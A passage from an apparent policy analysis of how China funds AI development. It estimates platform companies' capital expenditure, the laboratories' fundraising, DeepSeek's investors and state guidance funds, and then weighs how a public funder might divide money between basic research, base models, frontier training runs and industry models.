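Older estimates differ much more. Bank of America analysts thought in August 2025 that China's AI capital expenditure might reach 700 billion yuan that year, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. That is about 50% more than Rhodium Group's implied figure for 2025, and the wider scope may explain part of the gap. Goldman Sachs expected late in 2025 that the leading internet companies would invest just over $70 billion in AI in 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances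 mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Companies have since raised their plans substantially, and they could lower them again. Rhodium Group made its forecast two months before the US rule on remote access to chips, and warned then that US-China tension could cut off supply. Tencent and Alibaba have since said that the new curbs will slow their growth in AI, Stan reports.

### Why capital expenditure overstates training

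Much of a platform company's capital expenditure goes to things other than training, as Alibaba's explanation of its spending showed. Timing is also a problem, because the company records the full purchase of chips at once but uses them for years.

Suppose a company spends 100 billion yuan, of which 70 billion buys AI servers that last four years and spend 30 percent of their time on training. Training then uses up 21 billion yuan of equipment over four years, or about 5 billion a year. Reporting the full 100 billion as annual training spending would overstate it by a factor of about 19. These proportions are invented, and the companies do not publish the real ones. If training took 60 percent of the servers' time, the yearly figure would double to about 10 billion, or a tenth of the company's total spending.

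A comparison with the cost of a single run supports the same conclusion. The final pretraining run for DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost an estimated $15.7 million, as calculated earlier, which is about one nine-thousandth of $139 billion. Experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning add a great deal to that, but they would have to cost thousands of times as much as the final run to account for the difference.

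Capital expenditure can also rise without buying more compute. Over the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. That increase reduced the number of chips 10 billion yuan could buy from about 5,300 to about 4,200.

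Capital expenditure excludes some training costs, including researchers' salaries and most spending on data. It can also exclude payments for AI equipment or capacity. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026. These passed through its operating cash flow, so they were additional to its capital expenditure, which Rhodium Group puts at 59 billion yuan. Capital expenditure also excludes rented buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the largest platform company leases a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, so landlords have paid to build much of the capacity it uses.

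### Laboratories' fundraising and listings

The money AI laboratories raise is a closer measure of spending on training than platform companies' capital expenditure, because building models is the laboratories' main business. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together received 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan from private investors, stock-market listings and later share sales, according to 虎嗅网's account of Rhodium Group's findings, *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January and MiniMax a day later. The total excludes StepFun, which Caixin Global (2026) counts as the fifth leading start-up in the field.

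Laboratories depend on shareholders because they have little collateral to offer lenders. A laboratory's main asset is a few hundred researchers, whom a bank cannot take as security. Chinese banks readily accept data centres as security and lend cheaply to companies that own them. The median rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8 percent in 2025, and ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks in September 2026. Relying on shareholders exposes the laboratories to the stock market. Stan reports that the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43 percent between late July and 20 November.

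A laboratory may also hold the money for years before spending it. DeepSeek enlarged its second round partly because chip prices were rising and partly to build reserves in case the AI boom ended, according to 智东西. Valuations can also be mistaken for investment. Moonshot's rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, but only the cash investors paid for new shares was available for training.

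### Who invested in DeepSeek

DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan in two rounds in 2026. Company registration records show who invested and how they divided the shares. The amounts come from press reports, which DeepSeek had not confirmed as of 19 November, when 刘 (2026) reviewed the records in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*.

The partners' shares and the amounts reported in the press agree closely. Most of the outside money in each round went into a partnership set up for that purpose. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists every partner's share in the second partnership. Tencent holds 9.5653 percent and reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, so the whole partnership would have taken in about 104.5 billion. The reported total for the round is 105.5 billion, and the remaining 1 billion matches what the National AI Industry Investment Fund reportedly invested. Applying the same ratio to the other shares gives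 almost exactly round numbers, such as 8 billion yuan for China Mobile and 5 billion for a fund linked to the state insurer China Life, which would be unlikely if the reported amounts were wrong.

| Investor | First round, June 2026 (billion yuan) | Second round, October 2026 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, founder | about 20 | – |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL (battery maker) and associates | 5 | 10 |
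| Monolith (venture firm) | 3 | 7.5 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities (state-backed broker) | – | 8 |
| China Life-linked fund | – | 5 |
| China Telecom | – | 3 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | 1 |
| Others | about 12 | about 53 |
| Total | about 51 | 105.5 |

The founder supplied the largest part of the first round (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*), which leaves about 31 billion yuan from outsiders. The "others" in that round were mainly the internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the venture firm IDG. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (东方财富网, 2026) lists their shares. In the second round, the "others" included the delivery company Meituan, the phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely and about a dozen investment firms.

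State investors supplied 2 percent of the first round and 27 percent of the second, according to 智东西. The 27 percent figure matches the registered shares, which total about 28.7 billion yuan for China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, the China Life-linked fund, the investment bank CICC, a fund linked to the state chipmaker SMIC and the national AI fund. "State" is a loose label, because CITIC Securities, which is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's listing, may have wanted a financial return as much as any private firm did.

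The investors gained little control. 郑 reports that investors in the partnerships have no votes and that the national AI fund was the exception, holding its first-round stake of 0.28 percent directly. One state investor reportedly stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through a partnership of this kind.

### The National AI Industry Investment Fund and its peers

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025, with 60.06 billion yuan and a 13-year term. It may invest only in AI. An official from the industry ministry said in October 2026 that the fund had backed a number of good projects, but did not name the companies or give the amounts. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) identifies about 16 investments from company registers and news reports and compares the fund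 with two other state-backed funds.

| | National AI Industry Investment Fund | China Internet Investment Fund | China Mobile's supply-chain fund (链长基金) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | January 2025 | January 2017 | 2022 |
| Founders | Industry and finance ministries | Internet regulator and finance ministry | China Mobile |
| Size (billion yuan) | 60.06 | 100 planned, 30.1 paid in | 26 |
| Known investments | about 16 | 100 | 58 |
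| Of which AI | all | at least 36 | about 43 |
| Stock-market listings | none | 36 | at least 2 |

The national AI fund's known investments came to about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of its 60 billion yuan size. The second DeepSeek investment, reported a week later, raises the total to about 6.4 billion. The true amount must be higher, because the fund also led a round of more than $3.5 billion at Moonshot, and its share of that round is not public. Still, counting the full 60 billion yuan as spending in 2025 and 2026 would probably be a large overestimate.

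Its holdings include several model developers. It has invested in DeepSeek and Moonshot, put 1.4 billion yuan into Kling, Kuaishou's video-generation business, and owns 0.8 percent of iFlytek. It has also bought into robotics and AI security companies. The older funds focus less on models. Of the 36 AI companies that 战投观察 found in the China Internet Investment Fund's portfolio, 13 make chips and 6 develop large models. When China Mobile presented 21 of its fund's AI companies as a group in 2025, 4 of them worked on models. This supports Rhodium Group's view that state money goes mainly to hardware, though the newest fund is a partial exception. The evidence on that fund is thin, however, because the press is more likely to report stakes in famous laboratories than stakes in small suppliers.

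### Guidance funds and the retreat of foreign capital

All of these resemble government guidance funds (政府引导基金), which buy company shares with state money, often alongside private investors, to serve a policy goal. Managers of the national funds rarely choose companies themselves. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a 100-billion-yuan national venture fund that the planning agency and the finance ministry launched in 2025. It invests in three regional funds, which in turn invest in smaller funds, where private venture firms typically manage the money and pick the companies. Other investors join along the way, and the government hopes the fund will eventually draw in a trillion yuan.

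Foreign venture capital used to provide much of this funding. Firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs financed the early growth of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Deals with foreign investors made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018, but only about 20 percent by 2023. US-China tension drove much of the decline. The US government announced restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies in August 2023, and many firms split off or closed their Chinese operations before the rules took effect in January 2025. US listings, the usual way for foreign investors to get their money back, also became much harder.

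Private Chinese investors could not replace foreign capital. Financial rules from 2018 had cut off their largest source of funds, and Beijing's 2021 campaign against the big internet companies hurt others. Venture funds raised less in 2024 than in any year for almost a decade, and state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of the new money. The state stepped in partly because it had made AI a priority and partly because few other investors were left.

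State money comes with conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results within that time. Many require a company to invest in their area in return for funding. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target such as a listing date. The founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of those deals. Such an investment is somewhat like a loan, so companies may later have to return part of the money recorded as equity. Wang concludes that investors who are meant to wait 15 or 20 years in practice demand returns within three to five. Some funds have waited longer. The China Internet Investment Fund invested in the speech company Unisound in 2018 and kept its stake for seven years, until Unisound listed.

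By the end of 2024 the funds had 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital, or 6.44 trillion without those that finance public infrastructure partnerships. Both figures cover every industry and level of government, and they count each fund's registered capital, which can be far more than it has received. The China Internet Investment Fund, for example, had collected less than a third of its planned 100 billion yuan. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, puts actual investment by government venture funds in strategic industries at $912 billion over a decade. Much of that money came from local taxes, land sales and state-owned partners. The funds reached poorer regions that private investors avoided, and the companies they backed had produced less software beforehand but grew faster afterwards. Fast growth from a small base is common,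 so this does not show that officials chose well.

### The ledger and its overlaps

The telecom operators are the least visible investors. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists them with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the leading corporate investors in 2025. Rhodium Group's $139 billion total already includes their capital expenditure, so some of that money comes from state-owned companies. They also appear as shareholders.

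| Payer | Amount (billion yuan) | Period | Status | Possible use for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform companies, operators, Huawei and others | about 459 | 2025 | Estimated spending | Some |
| The same group | 932 | 2026 | Forecast | Some |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, within that group | 208 | January–June 2026 | Spent | Some |
| Alibaba's three-year plan | 380 | from February 2025 | Announced | Some |
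| Four laboratories | 9 | 2025 | Raised | Much |
| Four laboratories | 179 | January–August 2026 | Raised | Much |
| DeepSeek's second round | 105.5 | October 2026 | Reportedly raised | Much |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 | from January 2025 | Committed; about 6.4 traced to companies | Only through stakes in model developers |
| National venture guidance fund | 100 | from 2025 | Committed | Little; covers several industries |
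| Guidance funds at all levels, including local | 6,440 | up to end of 2024 | Committed | Unknown; covers all industries |
| China Mobile and China Telecom, stakes in DeepSeek | 11 | 2026 | Reportedly invested | Much |

The local line is the weakest because it stops before 2025 and has no separate amount for AI or for cities and provinces. A budget officer could improve it only by recording what each local fund has paid out. Compute vouchers would need a separate line.

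Adding up the column would count a lot of money twice. Suppose a platform company buys chips for 10 billion yuan and invests 2 billion in a laboratory, which spends the 2 billion renting those chips. Adding the chips, the investment and the rent gives 14 billion, but the two companies together have spent only 10 billion, all of it on chips. The simplest fix is to count equipment when a company buys it and ignore both the rent and the investment that funded the rent. If the laboratory had instead used the 2 billion to buy its own chips, the correct total would be 12 billion.

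Tencent is in a similar position. It has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek, a sum included in the laboratory lines, and if DeepSeek rents computing power from Tencent's cloud, some of that money returns to Tencent as revenue. Leasing creates the same difficulty, because a leasing company buys the equipment and the computing centre pays for it over time, so both may list it as investment. 虎嗅网 reports that more than half of the new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved finance leases.

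Chains of funds inflate totals faster. A national fund might give 10 billion yuan to a regional fund, which adds 10 billion from its province and passes all 20 billion to a city fund. If the city fund raises another 20 billion, companies can receive 40 billion. The three funds will have announced 10, 20 and 40 billion, so adding up their announcements gives 70 billion.

The third phase of the state semiconductor fund supplied 60 billion of the National AI Industry Investment Fund's 60.06 billion yuan. Listing the semiconductor fund's 344 billion and the AI fund's 60 billion as separate commitments therefore overstates the total by 60 billion. Private investment can be double-counted in the same way. 杨 found that the Monolith fund that put 7.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek had taken money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili, the tea-shop chain Mixue and the chipmaker MetaX.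 Each company could truthfully announce an investment in AI, but none of those announcements would add to the 7.5 billion.

### The gap with the United States

Rhodium Group estimates that China's build-out is 15 to 20 percent the size of the American one, and puts US data-centre investment at about $800 billion in 2026. Moody's expects the six largest US companies alone to invest more than $785 billion, roughly six times its total for China. Actual spending is consistent with these estimates. Google's parent, Alphabet, had $44.9 billion in capital expenditure in a single quarter, more than twice the combined total for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the quarter to June.

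Spending in dollars is an imperfect measure of what each country gets. Land and construction are cheaper in China, but a server with eight B300 chips, Nvidia's best, costs more than five times as much there as in most countries, according to 智东西. The gap in data-centre capacity is smaller than the gap in spending. At the end of 2025, the United States had 52 gigawatts and China had 28, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Caixin Global. These figures measure power supply and include older centres that do little AI work, so they don't mean that China has about half as many AI chips. The Chinese figure is also uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues counted just over 24 gigawatts building by building, and found that published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

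The gap in private investment is much wider. BMI, a research unit of the ratings company Fitch, puts private AI investment in the United States at about 23 times that in mainland China, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). Stan's 2025 figures, $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion, give the same ratio, so BMI may well have used them. The Chinese figure is already out of date. Chinese AI start-ups together raised about $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, The Bamboo Works reports. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, raised about $172 billion in the same quarter, more than ten times as much, though the two sums come from different data sets.

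A private investment total of this kind leaves out the largest spender in China, Alibaba, because buying servers with its own cash does not count as investing in a start-up. It also leaves out state funding. According to 虎嗅网, government funds and investment companies have supplied 47 percent of equity investment in Chinese AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, mainly state-owned, have supplied another 14 percent. The total also excludes cheap loans from state banks and the operators' data centres. Some state money may still be counted as private, because a private venture firm can invest on behalf of a government fund.

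By a rough calculation, adding guidance-fund money to China's $12.4 billion of private investment would cut the American lead from 23-fold to about eightfold. SCCEI's $912 billion comes to about $91 billion a year, and Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital up to 2023 went to AI-related companies, which would be about $23 billion a year. The estimate is generous to China because "AI-related" includes many companies that will never train a model, and it assumes that the past decade's average still holds. The sixfold gap in capital expenditure is a better guide to how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. The 23-fold gap mainly applies to start-ups backed by neither a platform company nor a state fund.

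## Choosing between base models, frontier models and applications

China's platform companies and laboratories already spend more on large models than most public funders could. Public money therefore does the most good where private money is scarce. Private funding varies widely across basic research, a shared base model, a frontier training run and industry-specific models. These options also differ in who benefits and how long the results stay useful.

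### What each option buys

A grant for basic research on algorithms pays for people and small experiments over several years. US funding gives an idea of the cost. *Reshaping the policy system of AI big model industry* (Qian, Yang and Shi, 2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation planned to give 18 AI institutes $360 million over five years and later announced $140 million for seven more, which is $20 million per institute in both cases.

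Companies pay for research that will soon lower their own costs, as DeepSeek did when it developed GRPO. They have less reason to fund theory that any competitor can read and use. Even a major result may do little for its inventor. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and almost all large models still use the design nine years later, but OpenAI was quicker to build on it. Most research projects produce nothing comparable, so the funder is paying for a small chance of a long-lived result.

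The funder of a shared base model pays for a general-purpose model and the documentation, maintenance and support that other organisations need to adapt it. Those organisations receive most of the benefit. Private laboratories already give such models away, though often without the support. A model's capabilities become outdated quickly, as V3's did once the cheaper V4-Flash appeared. Its reliability stays valuable for longer, because a hospital that has checked a model and trained its staff on it may want to keep the same version for years.

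A frontier training run puts a developer near the top of the rankings and gives its engineers experience that smaller projects cannot. Platform companies already pay for such runs. ByteDance alone was spending 90 billion yuan on AI chips in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *两会聚焦* (2025). The developer may keep little of the benefit. After DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 at 1 yuan per million tokens, Alibaba's cloud business cut some prices by up to 97 percent and other companies followed (DW, 2025), which passed much of the gain to users. A developer's lead may also last only a few months, until a competitor's next release.

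Funding for industry models covers sector data, tests, adapting a base model, and connecting it to machines or patient records. Some sectors don't need this funding. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, says in China Securities Journal's *以协同赢主动 代表委员回答AI发展之问* (2026) that companies making AI-guided surgical robots are already earning good profits. Rare diseases are a harder market because each has few patients. The company or hospital that uses an industry model gets most of the benefit, so a public funder can reasonably ask it to share the cost. The adapted model becomes dated once a better base model appears, but the data and tests can be reused with the next one.

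### The 2024 arguments

Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek wanted the state to pursue artificial general intelligence because he thought the gap with the United States could widen quickly. In March 2024 he estimated that his company's Spark model could match GPT-4 within six months, but that GPT-5 might then put China more than a year behind. He thought China could catch up in one to two years if it organised its computing power, data and training well. Yu reports that Liu wanted the state to fund research on algorithms, computing infrastructure, domestic open-source platforms, data, and studies of the ethics of general AI. Liu regarded products such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as applications of GPT-4's capabilities. If he was right, a better foreign model can overtake the products of a country that funds only applications.

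Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 prioritised specialised uses because he thought the field was only just opening, so China could compete in it immediately. He wanted government bodies and state-owned companies to open their operations to AI developers, starting with narrow tasks and developing each in depth. Businesses would first organise their knowledge and then use it to customise a model. Most delegates leaned towards Zhou's view. Yu found that they regarded general AI as a distant goal, although some had been enthusiastic about an all-out effort a year earlier.

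The disagreement rests partly on the technical question of whether a strong general model makes specialised ones pointless. Two researchers debated this at a Beijing panel the same month, and Bit Wise (2024) translated the exchange in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, thought that it does. He said each new OpenAI release put some companies out of business because a feature of the general model replaced their whole product. He gave translation software as an example, and said that a company whose specialised model scores 70 has to fear a general model that scores 90. Zhang therefore warned against assuming that China would succeed with AI applications just because it had done so with mobile internet applications.

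Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, replied that a small model might also score 90 on a particular task, and would then have the advantage of being cheaper. He had heard that some American companies found GPT-4 very expensive because it adapted poorly to their fields. Zhang answered that GPT-4 had not reached 90 yet. Li still doubted that one big model could do everything, since not all demand is for general abilities.

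Zhang and Li disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about quality. Zhang compared a specialised model scoring 70 with a general one scoring 90, while Li assumed both scored 90. The cheaper model is the better choice only when the difference in quality is small, so the answer depends on the task and can change as general models improve. Li still expected further gains from scale and thought Chinese companies and universities should work harder to catch up with OpenAI.

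### What Liu and Zhou asked for later

By March 2025 Liu's main request had narrowed to special funding for companies that develop AI chips in China and for companies that train large models on them (Ma, 2025, *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour*). He also wanted more encouragement for state-owned companies to prioritize buying models developed on domestic chips, China Daily reports. iFlytek would have been an obvious beneficiary, since Liu had described its Spark model a year earlier as the first Chinese large language model trained entirely on domestic computing power.

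In March 2026 he talked mostly about applications. He told China Securities Journal that the state should set up a national programme in which AI companies, hospitals and drug makers work together on rare diseases. He also proposed adding AI services to basic public health care and subsidising the computing power and software that one-person companies use. iFlytek sells medical AI, so he has an interest in these requests too.

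Zhou's position changed less, and in *2025 a crucial year for AI applications* (2025) he still emphasised applications. According to Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek, AI model a transformative approach to global innovation*, he told that year's Two Sessions that open-source models would beat closed ones. By March 2026 he had explained more fully how general models become useful, saying in China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) that agents guided by people who know the business turn general capabilities into specialised ones. He asked the government to build public platforms where small companies could develop agents cheaply, and he repeated his 2024 request for support for AI security companies like his own.

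Both men now stress applications, but this is weak evidence that applications give the best return. The government's 2026 work report had already called for faster adoption of AI agents and large-scale commercial use of AI, and delegates who want funding have a reason to ask for what the government has said it will support.

Gao thinks that the United States has deeper foundations in base models and theory, and that China is better at applications and engineering. Given that view, a funder looking for the quickest return would invest in applications and engineering, while one worried about dependence would invest in base models and theory. Wang Jian, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, would instead compare countries by how much their AI contributes to the world. He expects China to do well on that measure through open source, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on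 global impact over AI rivalry* (2026). By his standard, a base model can succeed by being widely used, even if it isn't the best.

### Money for other technical routes

Some researchers object to the choice between large general models and applications of them, because both rely on the same technology. Deng Zhonghan, a chip designer and political adviser who heads a national key laboratory, told China Securities Journal that today's AI has two basic faults. It uses too much power, and it gives the statistically most likely answer without understanding the subject, which could be fatal in critical tasks. His laboratory is developing processors that imitate the brain. City managers and wildlife conservation projects have begun using them in devices that recognise and describe a scene without a network connection. This shows that the chips are useful, but not whether they would fix the errors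 of large language models. Tsinghua University's *聚焦2026全国两会* (2026) also lists a call from Li Jinghong, another political adviser, to encourage different technical routes.

The state already funds several approaches to AI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two groups in Wuhan that want AI to learn by acting in real or simulated surroundings rather than only from stored data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation works with Huawei on Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data, and tests it in local industry. A Peking University institute, whose chief scientist Zhu Songchun promotes "small data, big tasks", is building a simulated society of millions of virtual people. The national science foundation included such simulation in its January 2025 guide to research on general AI.

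A funder would find it hard to judge the simulator as research because its developers also want it to monitor population flows and help officials govern large cities. Officials may therefore call it a success even if the AI inside it learns nothing new. The account by Hannas and colleagues relies heavily on announcements by the developers and their sponsors, which describe plans and finished platforms more than measured learning.

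Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who advises the State Council, made the best general case for such spending at the 2024 panel. He argued that a neglected route to AI might return as electric cars have. They competed with petrol cars early in the twentieth century, then lost the industry's attention and money for decades, and are now doing very well. Li Hang's experience is evidence against this. He said researchers had tried hard to replace the Transformer, and some alternatives looked good at small scale, but none surpassed it when scaled up.

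If Li is right, the stage most worth funding is the test between a promising small result and a full-sized model. A university often can't afford that test, and a company with a working Transformer has little reason to run it. A public funder could afford the chip time. V3's pretraining used about $5.3 million worth of chip time, so trying 20 designs with 1 percent as much compute each would cost about $1.1 million, and giving the best four 10 percent each would cost another $2.1 million. The total of about $3.2 million is less than the estimated $4 million for one run of V4-Flash. This plan suits designs that train on text, but robots and brain-like chips need other tests. Researchers' pay would be extra.

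### What free models and agents changed

In January 2025, ten months after Liu's forecast, DeepSeek released R1 and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. By 10 March 2026, Chinese developers had produced seven of the 28 leading language models on one index, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). China therefore came close to the frontier roughly when Liu had predicted, but private companies did most of the work, without the national programme he had wanted. Liu could reply that DeepSeek trained on American chips, a weakness his 2025 proposals addressed.

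Free models also weakened the case for paying for a general base model. A publicly funded one now has to offer something DeepSeek's does not to give users a reason to switch. Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, credits DeepSeek with making AI easier to develop and use, because its models are cheap to run and organisations can install them on their own machines. In March 2026 China's industry minister said that Chinese open-source models ranked first in the world for downloads, according to Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026). Downloads are a loose measure of adoption, since many people download a model and never use it. 01.AI's decision to build on DeepSeek instead of training its own models is stronger evidence.

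Events have mostly favoured Zhang in the dispute with Li. Cheap general models remove much of the cost advantage that Li expected small models to have. Suppose a company spends 5 million yuan a year adapting and maintaining its own model, and that running the model costs nothing. At DeepSeek-V2's price of 1 yuan per million tokens, the company would have to process 5 trillion tokens a year to break even. That is 0.25% of the tokens CAICT expected all outside customers of Chinese public clouds to process in 2025. If the general model cost 20 yuan per million tokens, the company would break even at 250 billion tokens a year, which a large bank might conceivably reach with agents that read and write all day.

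DeepSeek's own methods also fit Zhang's view, since it used its V4 specialists to train a single general model. Li's point about cost still holds in a different form, because V4-Flash is smaller and cheaper than V4-Pro but still general. Narrow models are still useful where there is no network, as with Deng's wildlife devices, or where an organisation must keep its data on site and has little hardware of its own.

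Agents have changed what industry funding should pay for. A developer can give a general model a company's documents, access to its software and a set of rules, and can often replace the model later without rebuilding the rest. This makes it easier to reconcile Zhou's preference for applications with Zhang's for general models, because the specialised part no longer has to be a separate model. If a funder still pays to train a separate model for every sector, those models may become outdated sooner than the rest of the system.

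Still, one reason to fund a shared base model is that companies could stop releasing theirs for free. Li Hang quoted a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Harry Shum that the leading company will not open its models, nor will the second if it hopes to catch the first, while the third and fourth may do so to gain an advantage. If the rule holds, Chinese laboratories, which have released open models while behind, will have less reason to do so as they catch up. DeepSeek's new investors may also want a return on their roughly 136 billion yuan.

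A public model could also be more open than a private one. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, set a standard for AI that requires full code, published parameters and transparent training data. *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), a policy brief on the Chinese commerce ministry's website, explains that these requirements are meant to let others reproduce the model. Most free models come without their training data. A small model that met the standard would let researchers study how training choices affect behaviour, and it would not have to compete with DeepSeek. Zhang Yunquan's proposal for a sovereign base model rests more on national control than on openness.

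These reasons justify a team that can train a decent model and publish everything about it, but not an attempt to match the best private model. Because free models are available, most of the budget is better spent on what organizations adapting them still lack, which is good data, trustworthy tests and computing power. Testing is probably the most neglected of these. A hospital choosing among a dozen free models mainly has the developers' own scores to go on, and an independent test would help every other hospital too, so none has much reason to pay for it alone. Liu's 2026 proposals include a good example of what could be done: entry standards for AI family doctors and continued monitoring after hospitals and clinics adopt them. Tests need to be renewed regularly because developers may train on the questions once they are public.

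Data is worth funding where useful records are scattered among many owners, as with rare diseases. Computing power is different because researchers can use it for any of the four purposes. A funder that pays for chips and lets users decide what to do with them will probably end up supporting whoever can use their full capacity soonest.

### What the government chose

In its August AI Plus plan, the State Council (2025) gave most space to applications. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation before turning to models, data and chips. It contains no promise of a national base model and no goal of general AI. On models, the council promised to strengthen basic theory, support "multi-path technology exploration" and new architectures, and build systems for assessing model capabilities.

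Other parts of the plan cover things companies tend to underfund. The council wants publicly funded projects to release copyrighted material lawfully, and it encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and lecturers' achievements. It also promised national pilot bases, where industries can share platforms for testing applications, and rules that tolerate some failed trials. According to an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, the emphasis on foundations is a sign of ambitions well beyond immediate uses. That is plausible, but the plan's only numerical targets are for adoption.

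China's current five-year plan, the 15th, goes a little further and promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online commentary. The commentary's title overstates the commitment, because the Chinese verb, 探索, means "explore" and the clause has no date, budget or responsible agency. A separate list of frontier projects includes a brain-inspired general intelligence system, which is good news for researchers like Deng.

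The plan is more specific about funding methods. It calls for basic research to receive a markedly larger share of research spending, for longer grants, and for new ways to choose projects on which reviewers disagree. Prizes and payment after results are to supplement ordinary grants. The government wants general and industry-specific models to develop together, with valuable applications driving improvement. It will study whether to build very large computing clusters and will try to lower computing costs for smaller companies. None of these passages gives amounts, so they show the government's priorities but not how it would divide a budget.

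Observers disagree about how strong the commitment is. Caixin's commentary calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written before the legislature adopted the plan, Arcesati expected planners to bet heavily on AI systems such as robots, but warned that this would not guarantee success. Both descriptions fit a government that is eager to use AI but cautious about promising to produce the most advanced models.

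Officials have kept to that course since. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang asked in February 2026 for a joint push on innovation, industry and applications. That month, the head of the commission that oversees central state-owned companies told them to supply computing infrastructure and spread AI across sectors, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). Official guidance on manufacturing, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET, aims for three to five general models in wide use across factories and for industry models in every sector. The target of three to five implies that Beijing expects several suppliers, not one national model. CPPCC (2026) records that the national advisory body's regular policy meeting at the end of July was about how to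 deepen AI Plus.

The goal of building an industry model for every sector is the most questionable of these choices. It made sense when a useful application needed its own model, but an agent can now use a general one. Officials could meet the target by funding dozens of models that few people need, while sectors still lack shared data and tests.

### Dividing a billion yuan

Suppose a public funder has 1 billion yuan for three years. It can compare the four uses by estimating the benefit from each yuan:

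Expected benefit = chance of success × share the market would not fund × yearly benefit × years of use

The numbers below are invented. They follow the arguments above and are meant to show which assumptions matter. The yearly benefit is the value to the public, in yuan, of each yuan spent on a project that works.

| Use | Chance of success | Share the market would not fund | Yearly benefit | Years of use | Expected benefit per yuan |
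|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 5% | 80% | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Industry models, with data and tests | 60% | 50% | 1 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Shared base model | 80% | 10% | 4 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Frontier run | 30% | 20% | 6 | 1 | 0.36 |

The funder should spread the money because the tenth research group or industry project will be weaker than the first. The table doesn't account for this, so a literal reading would put the whole budget into basic research. The funder might give 420 million yuan to three research groups, at the American price of $20 million each, and 350 million to data, tests and agents in a few sectors that private suppliers neglect. Another 150 million could support a small, fully documented base model. A pretraining run the size of V4-Flash's would take about 28 million of that at the earlier estimate, if the team can rent the chips, and the rest would pay for staff, data and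 experiments. The funder would keep the remaining 80 million in reserve.

Frontier models get no funding, partly because the budget is too small. The final pretraining run alone would cost about 11 billion yuan at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a funder with a tenth of that could not train a frontier model at all. A run as large as V4-Pro's is affordable, at about 110 million yuan, but it would mostly repeat what DeepSeek has done. A budget of 50 billion yuan would make a frontier model possible, but this option ranks below basic research in the table. One way for it to overtake basic research is if its chance of success doubled to 60 percent and the share the market would not fund tripled to 60 percent. A government that sees military value in a domestic frontier model might instead raise its estimate of the yearly benefit, which would have to be almost six times as large.

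The estimated benefit of basic research depends on a success rate that nobody knows. At 3 percent, the benefit only equals that of industry models, and at 2 percent it is well below. The estimate depends just as much on timing, because it falls to zero if results take six years to reach users and the funder counts only the first five. Local officials rarely stay in post that long, so the central government is a better sponsor of basic research.

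Industry models fall from second place to last if the funder picks a sector where companies would have paid for 90 percent of the work anyway, because the benefit drops from 1.2 to 0.24 yuan. Surgical robots may be such a sector. The funder can test for this by asking applicants to find a paying partner first. If several companies offer to cover the whole cost, the project doesn't need public money.

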